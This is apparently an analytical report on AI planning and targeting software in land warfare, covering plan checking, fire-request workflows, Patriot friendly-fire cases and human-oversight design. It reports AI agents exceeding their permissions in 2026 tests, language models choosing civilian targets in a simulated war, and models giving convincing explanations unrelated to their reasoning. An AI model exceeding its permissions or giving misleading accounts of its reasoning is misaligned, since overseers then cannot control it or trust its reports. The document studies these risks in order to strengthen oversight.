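Air planning methods suit some army problems better than others. Matching weapons to targets is much the same problem for artillery as for aircraft, where the software has to consider range, ammunition, time of flight and friendly troops near the target. Planning an attack across a river differs more from air planning. An air plan covers a limited number of aircraft, each with a known speed and fuel load, flying through mostly open sky. A brigade moves hundreds of vehicles that share roads, sink into mud and block each other at bridges, among civilians trying to leave. Its plan has to last for days, and commanders at several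 echelons fill in the details.

Park and colleagues describe some of the constraints a land simulation must add, such as keeping units within their own boundaries and moving soldiers in platoons under their leaders. If a game lets vehicles from different companies mix freely, it may produce an attack that works on screen but that no battalion could organise.

Evidence from planning staffs on land is much weaker than the evidence from DASH. Scale AI, the company behind MA-Bench, advertises a 36% cut in planning time in a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which cites results from Thunderforge. Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to put language-model planning tools into the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Those are joint headquarters, far above a division, and the figure is a supplier's claim about speed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, three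 of the four of whom work for Scale AI, provide more useful evidence for a buyer because they publish every failure.

A staff college could supply better evidence at little cost by giving two groups of students the same order, letting only one group use the software, and having instructors mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The time recorded for each group should include checking its plan.

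### Ten plans take forty minutes to check

Checking takes up much of the time that fast generation saves. If software needs $g$ minutes to produce $n$ plans, and an officer needs $r$ minutes to review each one, the total is

$$T = g + n\,r.$$

With DASH-2's ten plans in eight seconds, and an assumed four minutes of review for each plan,

$$T = 0.13 + 10 \times 4 \approx 40\ \text{minutes}.$$

People who write three plans in 16 minutes and hand them to a colleague for review finish in 28 minutes. A staff using the software takes 40 minutes, even though the software writes plans 400 times faster, because nearly all of that time is spent on review. Making the software another eight times faster would save only seven seconds. Several officers could divide up the reading, but then no one would have seen all the plans, and somebody would still have to compare them. A staff with less than 40 minutes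 will skim, which raises the risk of automation bias.

Written rules can do part of the review in less than a second. Each rule in the table compares a plan with data that the army already holds:

| Check | Data it uses | A plan it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Fuel carried, consumption, length of route | A 120 km route for vehicles that can drive 100 km and keep a reserve |
| Range | Positions of gun and target, type of shell | A target 27 km from a gun that reaches 24 km |
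| Time | Start time, speed, deadline | A 30 km march at 15 km/h from 04:00 to a bridge needed by 05:30 |
| Boundaries | Areas assigned to neighbouring units | A route that runs for 2 km through the next brigade's area |

Suppose each check rejects one of the ten plans. Six are left, and reviewing them takes 24 minutes instead of 40. The software can also send each rejected plan back to the generator with the reason for the rejection. An earlier start may fix the late march, and a fuel stop may fix the long route. If both changes work, the officer has eight plans to choose from, which take 32 minutes to review. If that is too long, the software can pick the three plans that differ most from one another, which take 12 minutes.

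Checking that each order makes sense by itself is also worthwhile. The sample plan in COA-GPT's published instructions contains an order for an aviation unit that carries the identification number of an infantry unit. A rule that compares the number in the order with the aviation unit's own number would catch this error, which a person would probably miss.

A rule about sensors and weather would have flagged the use of an infrared weapon under cloud, if someone had written the rule and the software had a forecast. No rule of this kind can detect that a plan misses the commander's purpose or leaves out something the staff should have considered, so the officer should spend the four minutes checking for those problems.

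### Comparing the plans that remain

IFPV, a system built by Huang and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China, combines all these methods. One program searches for routes that avoid known threats. A second runs a quick simulation of each route to estimate success, losses and time. A language model then writes timed orders for every aircraft, and a rule-based checker sends any orders that break a limit back for correction. The team tested IFPV in a two-dimensional simulation of bombers and fighters attacking a command centre behind air defences.

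When a language model wrote the whole plan in one step, 72% of attacks succeeded. The full system raised that to 86% and cut average losses from 2.3 aircraft to 1.3. Without the route search, the system's success rate fell to 65%, lower than that of the one-step plans. The experiment does not show how much the rule-based checker contributed, because the researchers never removed only that part.

The opponent in those runs was simple. Huang and colleagues also trained an opponent to predict where the attackers would fly and place its defences accordingly. Against that opponent, IFPV's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote by itself. A success rate from a simulator therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of opponent the plans faced.

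Reading plans can produce a different ranking from simulating them. A language model, human experts and a simulator each ranked the same seven plans. One plan read well but sent aircraft into the defenders' fire. The language model ranked it fourth, while the simulator and the experts ranked it sixth. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except for the order of the top two plans. Seven plans in one scenario are a small sample, and the researchers built the simulator themselves. Still, the experts' close agreement with the simulator is a reason to use their scarce time on the final few candidates.

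Any single score for a plan includes a decision about how heavily to count losses. IFPV's score starts with a plan's chance of success and subtracts its cost and its deviation from the planned routes, with each of the three multiplied by a weight. Suppose a simpler score used only the chance of success and expected vehicle losses. If Plan A has an 80% chance of success and an expected loss of 12 vehicles, and Plan B has a 70% chance and an expected loss of four, the weight given to each lost vehicle determines which plan scores higher.

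| Penalty for each vehicle lost | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 80 − 12 = 68 | 70 − 4 = 66 | A |
| 2 points | 80 − 24 = 56 | 70 − 8 = 62 | B |

A programmer who sets the penalty for losses makes part of the commander's decision. The screen should show success and losses separately, or let the commander set the penalty and see how the ranking of plans changes. It should also show the margin of error in each plan's simulated success rate. With 100 runs, a plan with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%, so a lead of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

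### Legal risk and harm to civilians

A plan can pass every check on fuel and range and still propose an unlawful attack. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how often language models chose civilian targets in a simulated air war. Six unnamed countries fought for 14 turns, with one model deciding for all six. On each turn, every country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

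Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 |

The models also chose about 15 to 17 strikes per simulation on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations and power plants. Drinkall gave each type of strike an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths for strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference and the model mattered more, although the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance.

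The percentages in the table depend on the length of the game. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can make as many as 252 choices in a game, so even Llama 3.1 picked a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them. But planning software also makes many choices. If one option in a thousand proposed an unlawful target, the 6,000 options that a DASH-2 supplier generated in an hour would include six.

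Drinkall is cautious about what the test can show. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no people played the same game for comparison. The models were ordinary commercial versions acting as national governments, whereas a brigade's planning software works within orders and legal limits. All three models are out of date. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same two companies, and none of their twenty models was a Llama. The rates in the table therefore do not describe the models an army would buy today, which might do better or worse. Drinkall's method is still useful because an army can repeat the test with its own model and instructions and a list of actions that suits a brigade.

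Planning software can also reject any plan that includes a strike on a listed hospital, school or camp before an officer sees the plan. It can record each rejection so that testers can count them. A legal adviser then has to examine the harder cases, such as a railway station that both troops and refugees use. The software's filter would not have stopped the Minab strike, because the records were wrong about how the building was being used.

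## Software that carries out steps under supervision

Once a commander has chosen a plan, much of the remaining work is passing requests between people. Suppose a battalion wants artillery fire on an enemy gun across the river. One person checks the map, another checks the airspace, an officer approves the request, and a soldier sends the details to the guns. Semi-autonomous software can collect the data, run the checks and pass the request on, stopping wherever a person has to decide.

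### Building the workflow

Developers first define the job as a workflow, a fixed sequence of named steps. For each step, they list the data it needs, the results it can return and the step that follows each result. An ordinary program runs the sequence, so a recognition network or a language model can do the work inside a step but cannot skip the next one. If a language model copies the wrong grid reference from a message, a later step may still catch the error.

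Each step also needs its own permissions. A step that summarises requests may read reports and write a draft, but it needs no access to the radio. David Jedynak of Curtiss-Wright, which sells military computers, told the defence writer Osborn that armies should think of AI as a user who needs credentials, partly because it might move data unintentionally. This helps, but an officer's login covers everything the officer might do in a day, far more than one step needs. General-purpose AI agents exceeded their permissions in tests during 2026, so an agent should hold only the permissions for its current step. Separate software that the agent cannot change should enforce them.

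A language model may not follow a safety rule in its prompt, such as an instruction not to propose fire near hospitals. A separate program between the model and the radio should therefore enforce this as a fixed rule, and the model must not have permission to edit the rule or the list of hospitals.

At some steps the software waits for a person, and designers have to choose what happens if nobody answers. At level 4 of the scale of delegation, the software goes ahead when the time runs out. For anything that could hurt people, it should hold the request and tell the sender that it has done so, so that an officer's absence delays the action rather than letting it go ahead without approval.

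Finally, the software records every step, with the time, the data, the version of any model, the result and the name of anyone who acted. Each request should keep the same number, and no other request should reuse it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, illustrates the risk with the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In one reconstruction, the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This would explain why several crew members reported that the airliner was descending.

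### Four checks on a request for fire

In the US 4th Infantry Division, a target passes through four groups of staff before a howitzer fires, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). The first group vets the target, largely by hand. The second manages the airspace and chooses how to attack. The third picks an artillery unit that is well placed and has enough ammunition, and the fourth directs the gun.

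Software could run some of the checks before an officer considers the request. The table gives a general example:

| Check | Question | Why the answer might be "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Is the target in the unit's own area, or has the neighbouring unit agreed? | A new order has moved the boundary, and one headquarters has not received it |
| Protected sites | Is the target far enough from every listed hospital, school and camp? | The record of a nearby building is too old |
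| Airspace | Is the shell's path clear of friendly aircraft and drones? | A drone has stopped reporting its position |
| Authority | May this officer approve this kind of fire, here and now? | The software cannot confirm the officer's login |

If any check fails, the software rejects the request and gives the reason. If none fails but at least one returns "unknown", it holds the request. If all four pass, the request goes to an officer, who may still refuse it.

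Software that allows only "pass" and "fail" has to record an unknown result as one of them, and it can easily do this by accident. For example, a program that searches the data layer for aircraft near the shell's path gets an empty list both when the sky is clear and when the aircraft feed failed ten minutes ago. The check therefore has to look at how old the feed's data is as well as what it contains.

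Suppose three of the four checks pass, but a friendly drone last reported its position four minutes ago. The software holds the request and shows the drone's last position to the officer in charge of airspace. That officer calls the drone's operator, learns that it has landed, and enters this under their own name. The software then repeats all four checks, because the other three results are now several minutes old as well. The request reaches the approving officer only after that.

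Holding requests costs staff time. If each check independently returns "unknown" for 5% of requests, the share with at least one unknown is

$$1-0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

A division with 200 requests a day would have to sort out about 37 of them, which would take almost two hours at three minutes each. If jamming raises the rate to 20% per check, the division would have to sort out about 118, which would take nearly six hours. Officers under that pressure may start clearing holds without investigating them. It would be better to do more of the work in advance. When the commander approves the river crossing, the staff can agree boundaries with neighbouring units, update the list of protected sites and reserve airspace for the guns. This speeds up later requests without giving the software more autonomy.

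If the link fails before approval, the request simply waits until it expires. If it fails after approval, the headquarters may not know whether the guns received the order. If it sends the order again as a new one, the guns may fire twice. The second copy must carry the same number as the first, so that the gun unit's software can discard a duplicate. A cancellation can also get lost, so the gun unit's own computer must enforce the order's expiry time.

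### The Artillery Execution Suite

The US Army is developing the Artillery Execution Suite to replace the artillery's main software, which entered service in 1995. The Army reports that the suite's developers started with coordination tasks, such as creating a target, then switched to sending coordinates and firing data to the weapon. At Fort Bragg in May 2025, a separate joint targeting program sent a mission through the old artillery software to the suite, which sent it to a rocket launcher for a dry run.

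A warrant officer who took part said the joint targeting program was set to run all coordination and deconfliction for corps and divisions. If so, checks on boundaries and airspace will probably happen outside the suite, and the suite would depend on that program to pass on every hold and cancellation.

In September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division attacked one target with the old program and another with a beta version of the suite. Breaking Defense describes the suite as a way to pass data along faster and do some of the analysis. In its account, staff vet the target and choose the weapon and the unit that fires it. The trial was narrow. Officials said it validated the system but did not stress it, and the division had no choice of which guns to use. Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* adds that the Army left jamming for later trials.

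The clearest evidence of greater speed comes from a rehearsal a few days earlier. Soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting a problem with how the old program counts days. With the new one, the gun was online before they had finished digging the holes that steady it. Ellis, the division's commander, thought this proved to soldiers that the software would make their lives better. Faster setup is a real improvement for a gun crew that may have to move within seven or eight minutes to avoid return fire. But the comparison covers only the setup of one gun on one day, when the old program had a fault, and not how quickly officers decide whether to fire.

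The suite has since moved to larger trials. An artillery officer told Jackson that Ivy Mass would be the first assessment of a containerised version, packaged to run on different kinds of computer. That exercise, in May 2026, used all the layers of NGC2 across two brigades, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. Ellis later gave a figure of less than four minutes to process a target, but didn't separate the time taken by the software from the time taken by staff.

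### Asgard

Britain's Asgard covers more of the sequence, from finding a target to attacking it. Rozouvan reports in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* that AI identifies and prioritises targets from any sensor and then suggests weapons. According to Calibre Defence, Helsing's software in the prototype recognised targets in drone video and put each one into a standard-format message. A mesh network running Anduril's software helped carry the messages, and one of Helsing's strike drones received its target this way.

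A person still has to approve an attack, but the system could technically run without human oversight, according to a report in The i Paper cited in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones. Insiders did not rule out running it that way if legal and ethical considerations changed. The approval step therefore depends on how the software is configured, and the army needs to control who can change that. Removing the step should require a new software release and a named senior official's signature, and operators should not be able to do it from a settings menu.

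The claims about speed come from people promoting the system. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said after a trial in Estonia in May 2025, "What took hours, now takes minutes" (British Army). Drone Wars quotes a bolder version, in which "hours or even days" became "seconds or minutes". Going from two hours to two minutes is 60 times faster, while going from one day to ten seconds is more than 8,000 times faster. Neither version makes clear what period was timed. A third claim is the robot maker ARX's tenfold figure, from an exercise in Kenya in 2026. ARX also told West that its robots can work up to 20 kilometres ahead of troops, where a doubtful sighting would be hard to check in person.

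Asgard is part of a wider British targeting network that the government has promised for 2027, with more than £1 billion in funding. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) finds strong foundations but recommends tests at realistic scale that measure battlefield outcomes as well as data sharing. Such tests could also time each step separately and count how many targets were wrong.

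### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a much longer record. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives an insider's account in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where different kinds of objects are much easier to confuse. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence a decision. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode.

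In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Analysts have disputed how many missiles Patriot hit, but the Army was pleased with its performance. Hawley argues that the Army's pride turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Hawley warned about the human side of such automation in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

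### The Tornado

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) request and got no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

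The findings of the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describe several failures that combined:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about.
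- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and had a poor picture of the aircraft around it.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

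US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but found those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, injuring no one.

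After the Tornado incident, commanders had required batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give people a second chance to check before firing.

About a week after the F-16 incident, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when operating close together and tracking the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

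An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to a newspaper article in the AI Incident Database. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told the newspaper he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

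### Why the crews trusted it

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopped them. The board also found three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating method was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a war with 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles.

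Patriot's friendly-fire record has the same base-rate problem as the search for rare vehicles in drone images. US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The same two errors look rare when measured against all 41,000 sorties, at about one in 20,000.

The board wanted operators to have more control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines why operators had not used the control they already had. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to people, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had revealed that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training consisted largely of rote drills and did not include this information. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army board concluded that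 Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

A general asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably and argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Having a person approve each shot would not solve the problem if that person had no time, training or independent information.

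*Machine Failing* traces the problem back further, to a development process in which soldiers first tried the software when it was nearly finished and too late to redesign. In this view, even experienced crews could have done little in a minute with faulty identification data. Hawley also criticises late testing, and the two accounts suggest that armies should let gun crews and airspace officers try a workflow while developers can still change it.

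After the second shooting, the Air Force's crude first remedy was to take away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews seldom have time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight and taught crews that the system could be wrong. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar incidents still happened in operational tests.

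### Lessons for newer software

Some of the lessons apply directly to the fire-request workflow. "Ready" should never also mean "fire". When an officer clears a hold, the request should return to the checks, and the screen should state what will happen next. A missing reply should count as "unknown", because neither a broken transponder nor an enemy missile replies. The workflow should remove permissions as data sources drop out, because the battery with the worst information had permission to fire by itself.

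Holding by default suits most artillery requests, but it would be a bad rule for missile defence, where a delay can kill the people the system protects. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large missile attack. An army can limit the risk by allowing such operation only against certain kinds of target, in certain places and for a limited time.

Other remedies depend on Patriot's written criteria for classifying aircraft. The British inquiry could recommend tightening these criteria to match the missiles that Iraq actually had. A neural network has no such criteria, so engineers have to retrain it or constrain it with a fixed rule, such as a ban on firing into the corridors that friendly aircraft use to return. Teaching crews the known faults is also harder, because retraining can remove some faults and introduce others. Crews need a new list of faults for each version, and their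 experience with the old version may mislead them.

After 2003, the Army taught Patriot trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of an object. Software that classifies objects by written criteria can help by showing which criteria the object met. A language model will also produce a reason if asked, but the reason may sound convincing and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The officer should check the original image, the IFF record and the flight plan instead.

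## Making sure that a person really decides

An officer has made a decision if they compare the software's label with the original image and the flight plan before approving a shot. When forty requests are waiting, however, an officer may approve each one after reading a single line. The log shows a name and a time in both cases, so a recorded approval is weak evidence that the officer really decided.

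### What a real decision needs

Suppose the division's software nominates a vehicle in a farmyard across the river. It shows the duty officer a cropped picture, the label "armoured vehicle" and a score of 0.9.

The officer needs enough time to examine the evidence, including some that the software did not select. The cropped picture contains whatever made the network respond, so it will resemble a vehicle. The full frame may show hay bales and a line of washing. A scout who watched the farm yesterday may know that the owner keeps a tracked digger. With only the crop and the score, the officer can check little more than whether the two agree.

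The officer also has to know what errors this version of the software tends to make. An officer who has heard that it mistakes tracked diggers for armoured vehicles will look for the digger's arm. Without that knowledge, the officer may feel uneasy about an identification scored at 0.9 but still find it hard to reject.

A refusal also has to stop the request. If the software can send a refused request to another officer without noting the earlier refusal, it gets as many attempts as there are officers. If three officers each independently refuse a bad request nine times in ten, the chance that at least one approves it is 27%.

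An officer must be able to refuse a strike without extra work or penalty. Approval becomes the easier choice when officers have to write reasons only for refusals, or when a commander ranks shifts by their number of strikes. Requiring one line of reasons for either decision removes some of the pressure to approve.

An inspector can look for each of these conditions in a headquarters' records:

| What the officer needs | Evidence that it is missing |
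|---|---|
| Time | Approvals that came faster than anyone could open the full image |
| Independent information | Officers rarely open a source that the software did not attach |
| Knowledge | Officers miss known types of error when testers plant them |
| Authority | Refused requests went ahead anyway |
| No penalty | Performance reports count approvals or strikes |

The number of refusals also helps show whether an officer is checking nominations. If trials show that 5% of nominations are wrong, 500 of them should include about 25 errors. An officer who approved all 500 was probably not checking them, unless someone else had already removed the bad ones.

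### Eighty proposals an hour

If a careful review takes three minutes, one officer handles 20 cases an hour, so 80 proposals an hour need four officers. One officer working alone would have only 45 seconds for each. Four officers would be busy every minute, and a single call to a drone operator would start a backlog. With five, each would have about 12 minutes an hour to spare.

The number of wrong proposals that get through is

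$$W = N\,e\,(1-d),$$

where $N$ is the number of proposals, $e$ is the share that are wrong and $d$ is the share of the wrong ones that the officers catch. In a 12-hour shift, 80 an hour makes 960 proposals. If 5% are wrong, that is 48. Suppose officers catch 90% of errors when they have three minutes and 60% when they have 45 seconds:

| Review | Share of errors caught | Wrong proposals approved in 12 hours |
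|---|---|---|
| Four officers, three minutes each case | 90% | 5 |
| One officer, 45 seconds each case | 60% | 19 |
| Approval without looking | 0% | 48 |

The two detection rates are assumptions, and a headquarters would have to measure its own.

Better software does not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes that get through. Suppose a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officers, having seen few errors for weeks, now catch 60% of them instead of 90%. About eight wrong proposals then get through each shift, up from five. A drop that large may be unusual, but a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found the same tendency: people made more errors by trusting automation too much when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

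If each reviewer catches 90% of errors and the two are independent, adding a second reviewer cuts the share of errors missed from 10% to 1%, or about one wrong proposal every two shifts. They can only be independent if the second officer doesn't see the first one's answer, and even then the same good decoy may fool both. Adding a second reviewer also raises the number of officers needed from four to eight.

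An army that doesn't have enough officers to review its software's proposals can reduce the number they receive. The software could send each officer on duty at most 20 proposals an hour and hold the rest. Somebody then has to decide which proposals go first, because one at the bottom of the queue may expire before anyone reads it.

### Experiments on misplaced trust

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

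After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. If that holds for soldiers, a half-day introductory course could do harm.

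However, the experiment is better evidence of who defers to software than of who defers when they shouldn't, because switching to correct advice is not a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, separated the two by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background. The margins of error, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%,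 do not overlap.

This is encouraging, but it is unclear what made the cadets better. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training was the reason but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test three years before the cadets did. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and earned very little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. They were students, and serving officers under fire may behave differently. Earlier studies of US military samples mostly asked about attitudes. They found soldiers who trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

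The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. Those figures are probably far too high, because the study seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received advice in about 524 of them, which is close to the 516 that the study counts.

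For the same reason, 8.3% is a low estimate of the errors that would get past a cadet. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the software had no answer to change. At the two groups' rates, cadets would let through at least four of the 48 wrong proposals in the shift above, and civilians at least nine.

Neither experiment tested whether people notice what the software fails to point out. A headquarters needs to know this, because an officer who spends the day reviewing alerts may stop looking at the rest of the river.

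Distrusting the software can also get people killed. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the airliner down. Training that only teaches officers to doubt the software could make this kind of error more common.

### Designing the approval screen

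Many suppliers offer a written explanation beside each recommendation. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made people think critically and verify the output for themselves. A button that opens yesterday's image of the farm is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the vehicle looks armoured.

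A natural way to get officers to think is to ask for their judgement before showing them the software's answer. An officer who has already typed "digger" has to reconsider the picture if the software's label is "armoured vehicle". In both aircraft experiments, every participant answered before receiving advice, so the results cannot show whether answering first helped. Answering first also takes time. If it adds a minute to each three-minute case, an officer handles 15 cases an hour instead of 20. To save time, a headquarters could ask for the officer's judgement first in only one case out of five, chosen at random.

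An experiment has partly tested the effect of showing uncertainty. Cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time, so they practically ignored the description. Officers may therefore need training before a confidence score can help them. However, the advice in the experiment was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as well tested, so paying attention to the description could not improve anyone's answers. Paying attention to confidence scores on a real screen could improve answers if the scores are calibrated.

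Testers can also plant errors, as airport security does when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. This keeps officers alert and measures how many errors they catch, but a precise measurement takes many cases. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error from about 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the margin narrows to about 71–87%. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and a separate program must block them from reaching a gun.

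A screen can also make the officer choose between alternatives. Instead of "approve" and "refuse", it could offer "armoured vehicle", "farm or building machine" and "cannot tell", and hide the software's label until the officer chooses. For courses of action, it could show two plans with different drawbacks and no recommendation. The aircraft experiments provide no evidence on this either, since participants had only two possible answers.

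An army can settle these questions itself by giving half its crews one screen and half another, with the same planted errors on both. To reliably tell an 80% detection rate from a 90% one, it would need about 200 planted errors for each screen, which a large exercise could provide.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the directive's definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system can attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The term "semi-autonomous software" is broader and also covers programs that order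 fuel.

The definition depends on the word "selected". If software searches 10,000 image tiles, proposes one vehicle and an operator approves it in two seconds, the operator has nominally selected the target. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a missile in flight and a vehicle in a farmyard require different treatment. But testers cannot measure "appropriate", so an army has to set measurable requirements, such as three minutes for each case and at least one source that the software did not choose.

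The phrase "specific target groups" is also hard to apply. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks nearby, or who is responsible if they attack the wrong ones. After 20 minutes, the tanks could be several kilometres away, and other vehicles could have driven into the area. A cautious rule would end the approval when the formation breaks up and require a new decision for each tank.

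The directive may change soon or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check for a newer one. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and says that commanders remain accountable, but accountability does little good if a commander has only one officer to handle 80 cases an hour.

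Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to question the speed of the revision. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then stop letting the United States use their bases. An enemy would have a motive to cause such an incident by deceiving hastily fielded software.

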